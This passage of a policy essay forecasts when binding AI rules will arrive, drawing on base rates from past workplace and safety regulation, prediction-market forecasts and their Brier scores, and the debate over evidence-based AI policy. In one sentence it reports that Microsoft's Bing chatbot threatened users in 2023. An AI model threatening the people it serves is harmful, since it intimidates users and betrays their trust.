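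| Reference class | US federal, by end of 2028 | US federal, by end of 2031 | Any binding standard, by end of 2028 | Any binding standard, by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 73 named hazards | 3% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Already in rulemaking (58 OSHA standards) | under 17% | 36% | at least the federal figure | at least the federal figure |
| After a disaster (10 cases) | 60% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

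The disaster row is the least reliable because it includes only disasters that historians of regulation remember. There must be many more that, like the dinitrophenol poisonings, led to no law of their own.

The rows differ mainly because they apply to different situations. The hazard in the example belongs in the top row until an agency starts work on a rule or people are badly hurt, at which point the forecaster should switch rows. Adding an allowance for a possible disaster to the top row would count disasters twice, because the row already reflects them. A disaster or outbreak came before at least seven of the 16 standards in the table of 20 hazards.

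### Reasons to expect faster rules

Legislators now have AI laws to copy, such as California's 2025 law on frontier models (Center Forward, 2026). A state could add a new danger from these models to a similar law. Older cases support raising the probability of a quick rule. Congress moved quickly after the elixir deaths, thalidomide and *Exxon Valdez* partly because bills already existed. But a template helps only with hazards that resemble the original, and states can be slow to copy it, as when South Carolina passed its boiler law 98 years after Massachusetts.

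Governments can also use emergency and export powers, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. These powers shorten the wait once officials want to act. TSA acted about three weeks after the Colonial attack, but it had held the same power through nine years of earlier warnings about pipelines. OSHA's emergency standards often failed in court, and an order to a single company does not count as a standard.

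The third reason is public attention. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a prominent issue. The outgoing Congress had done little on AI. In September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to legislate before the election was essentially gone. That week Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three Senate bills, one on a kill switch, one to ban superintelligence and one on AI safety. None had a date for a vote.

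Elections have sped up rules before. OSHA issued four of its 16 rules on NIOSH's early hazards in 1978, after Carter replaced Ford. But Carter, as the new president, could appoint the head of the agency. Until January 2029, the new Congress needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses, to enact a law. If attention fades as it did after Three Mile Island, much of it will be gone by then.

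### Reasons to expect slower rules

A rule is easier to write when the hazard has a known fix, as SQL injection did and prompt injection does not. Measurement is a problem too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, objects that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, or even the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. The framework would leave a federal centre to develop these methods later with the companies being measured. In the EU, missing technical standards have already delayed the rules for high-risk AI, and the authorities were not ready either. Forkast reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the bodies that must enforce the AI Act. The older cases suggest that rapid change delays detailed technical rules more than procedural ones, such as the Joint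 Commission's requirement that hospitals write their own alarm policies.

Deregulatory policy has repeatedly blocked or undone federal rules. Congress annulled the ergonomics rule in 2001, OSHA dropped its dust rule in 2017, and President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI before the reporting rule was final. But a government friendlier to regulation is not enough by itself to produce binding rules, since Howard found that OSHA's output of health standards fell under both parties.

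The effect of competition between countries is harder to test, because few of the older hazards came from industries that governments considered strategically important. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, attribute the European Commission's proposals to loosen its digital laws, including the AI Act, to growing geopolitical competition. Yet Britain and the EU both regulated default passwords without waiting for a general American law. This evidence suggests that competition is more likely to weaken rules or push back their start dates than to prevent them.

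Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, could close off state legislation, the fastest route to binding AI rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). That November, Republicans tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot erase a state law and exempts laws on child safety, according to State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation*, so the rules on companion chatbots and minors are probably safer than others.

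Supporters of a moratorium, such as Gundani (2025), argue that it would prevent a patchwork of laws and give Congress time to write a national one. The Institute for Security and Technology fears that Congress would cancel the state laws at once and then need years to build the federal system. Boilers are a partial precedent. Their makers faced a different rule in each state, but got a uniform code eight years after the first state law, without federal pre-emption, because engineers wrote one and states adopted it.

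### An adjusted forecast

The five AI hazards dated so far can serve as the intuitive estimate in Kahneman and Tversky's formula. Three had a binding standard somewhere in the world within two years, and four within two and a half. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a 60% chance of a binding standard by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2031.

The formula also needs a figure for predictability, and NIOSH's early documents provide a rough one. GAO listed 51 hazards still waiting in 1976, of which 14 eventually got an OSHA rule and 37 did not. Nine of the 51 were suspected of causing cancer, and five of those got a rule. If a forecaster picks one hazard from each group and guesses that the suspected carcinogen got the rule, tossing a coin when both or neither is suspected, the guess is right for about 62% of pairs. Predictability is therefore 2 × 0.62 − 1, or about 0.25.

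The chance of any binding standard by the end of 2028 is then 3% + 0.25 × (60% − 3%), or about 17%. By the end of 2031 it is 15% + 0.25 × (80% − 15%), or about 31%. A forecaster who knows more than whether a hazard is severe might justify a predictability of 0.5, which would raise the two figures to roughly 32% and 48%. The formula was designed for quantities such as book sales, so it is only approximate for probabilities. The calculation also mixes two definitions of a binding standard, because a law in a single American state or foreign country counts for the AI cases, while only nationwide standards count for the 73 older hazards.

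The AI cases give no reason to raise the federal figure. None of the five hazards had a US federal standard within its first three and a half years, and the one for sexual deepfakes took 7.4 years. But the new Congress is a reason to go slightly above the base rate, and the change of president in January 2029 widens the range in both directions. For a hazard chosen without knowing how famous it will become, a reasonable forecast is about a 5% chance of a binding federal standard by the end of 2028 and 15% by the end of 2031.

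### Published forecasts

The fullest expert study of European AI rules is a Policy Delphi, a survey in several anonymous rounds that aims to map disagreement as well as find consensus. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people in April 2024 and published the results in December 2025. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second. The 29 participants were mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff, and only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The researchers did not ask the panel to revise its first answers, which is a step in a standard Delphi.

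| Statement | Share who thought it likely or very likely | Share who thought it desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over ten years, leaving regulatory gaps | 81% | 0% |
| Safety concerns will severely restrict ever larger models within a few years | 9% | 48% |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |

Ojanen and colleagues call the distance between the last two columns a "desirability-probability gap". They say later events supported the panel's doubts about severe limits on large models. That is fair, although the US government briefly forced two models off the market in June 2026. The panel answered on a five-point scale, mostly without precise dates, so nobody can score its answers as probability forecasts. The experts strongly opposed relying on industry self-regulation, and they thought funding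 for enforcement mattered more to the AI Act's future than how the Act was drafted. Only a small share of the panel came from industry, which probably affected the result on self-regulation more than the one on funding.

Crowds and betting markets give probabilities, which anyone can score once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

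The crowd question in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* would resolve yes only if a law with binding duties specific to AI systems was enacted by the end of 2025. No law qualified. The Take It Down Act did not count because it regulates the publication of images, not AI systems themselves. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus stood at 5% in August 2025, according to *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). The betting site Polymarket also settled its 2025 question as no after $128,900 of trading, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*.

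Prediction markets put the chance of new AI rules much higher for 2026. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives the March price on Kalshi, a regulated betting exchange. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* copy Polymarket's prices from mid-May and early June. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers any new safety requirement on general-purpose models. Nothing had met these markets' criteria by early December, so the last column assumes nothing will by the end of the year.

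| Question | Forecast | Made in | Brier score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1% | just before close | 0.0001 |
| Federal AI law before 2026 (Metaculus) | 5% | August 2025 | 0.003 |
| Limits on language models in law by January 2027 (Kalshi) | 32% | March 2026 | 0.10 |
| AI safety law before 2027 (Polymarket) | 30% | May 2026 | 0.09 |
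| AI safety law before 2027 (Polymarket) | 9% | June 2026 | 0.008 |
| Safety law or executive order in 2026 (Manifold) | 37% | January 2026 | 0.14 |
| Safety law or executive order in 2026 (Manifold) | 26% | May 2026 | 0.07 |

RAND's forecast was the easiest to get right because it was the last one made before the deadline. Some of the others were based on very few people or very little money. The January price on Manifold came from three traders, and Polymarket's question had only $1,900 available to trade against in May, so a single buyer could have moved the price a long way.

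An automated trader on Manifold illustrates the inside view that Kahneman warned about. In May it raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after news that the White House was studying a system for vetting new models before release. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June provided for voluntary vetting.

A forecaster who said 3% every year will have been more accurate than every 2026 price if the year ends without a law. But after two years of "no" outcomes, we can't tell a forecaster with good judgement from one who always expects nothing to happen. A 3% forecast is also low for these questions, because a law on any one of many AI hazards would resolve them as "yes".

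In the longest-running forecast, which is still open, Metaculus asks whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The forecast probability was 35% in August 2025 and 25% that November, when Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) listed it. A 25% chance over a little more than three years is about 9% a year, close to the 8% annual rate at which the 20 older hazards gained a binding standard of any kind. The forecast is higher than the pooled base rate for a federal rule, but the gap is small given that the hazard is prominent and an executive order would be enough.

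### Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Some people take a low forecast as a reason to start early, while others fear that early rules will fix the wrong problem.

In the early 1980s, the technology scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its harms well enough to regulate it. Once the harms are visible, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is hard. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Rules that come too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A member of the Delphi panel pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed.

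Some people want strong evidence before governments act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. The investor Martin Casado wants to know AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, before government departs from current law. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier model bill in 2024, he asked for practices "rooted in science and fact".

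Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a very high evidence threshold delays the evidence itself. Companies hold much of the information and publish what suits them. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and some have no precedent, as when *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 scientists behind the *Path* article had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

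Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government institute to study AI risks.

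Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the measures are too burdensome, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones. The second is that process rules lead to tighter rules later. They accept that this can happen, but say it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers.

Among the older cases, medical devices best support their view. The FDA heard about very few device problems in hospitals until Congress made reporting compulsory in 1990, and the agency later used such reports to justify stricter controls on surgical staplers. California's experience also suggests that process rules are easier to pass, since the law Newsom signed a year after his veto consists mainly of them.

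Critics of early regulation also have good examples, mostly of substantive rules. OSHA still enforces many of the exposure limits it copied in 1971, because changing them proved hard. Colorado dropped most of its duties on AI discrimination before they applied to anyone. Anyone who regulates early should therefore plan for revision, as the card companies did by updating their security standard every few years.

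Process rules can also take years. CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents was still unfinished more than four and a half years after Congress ordered it. That rule would collect the sort of evidence that Casper and colleagues want for AI.
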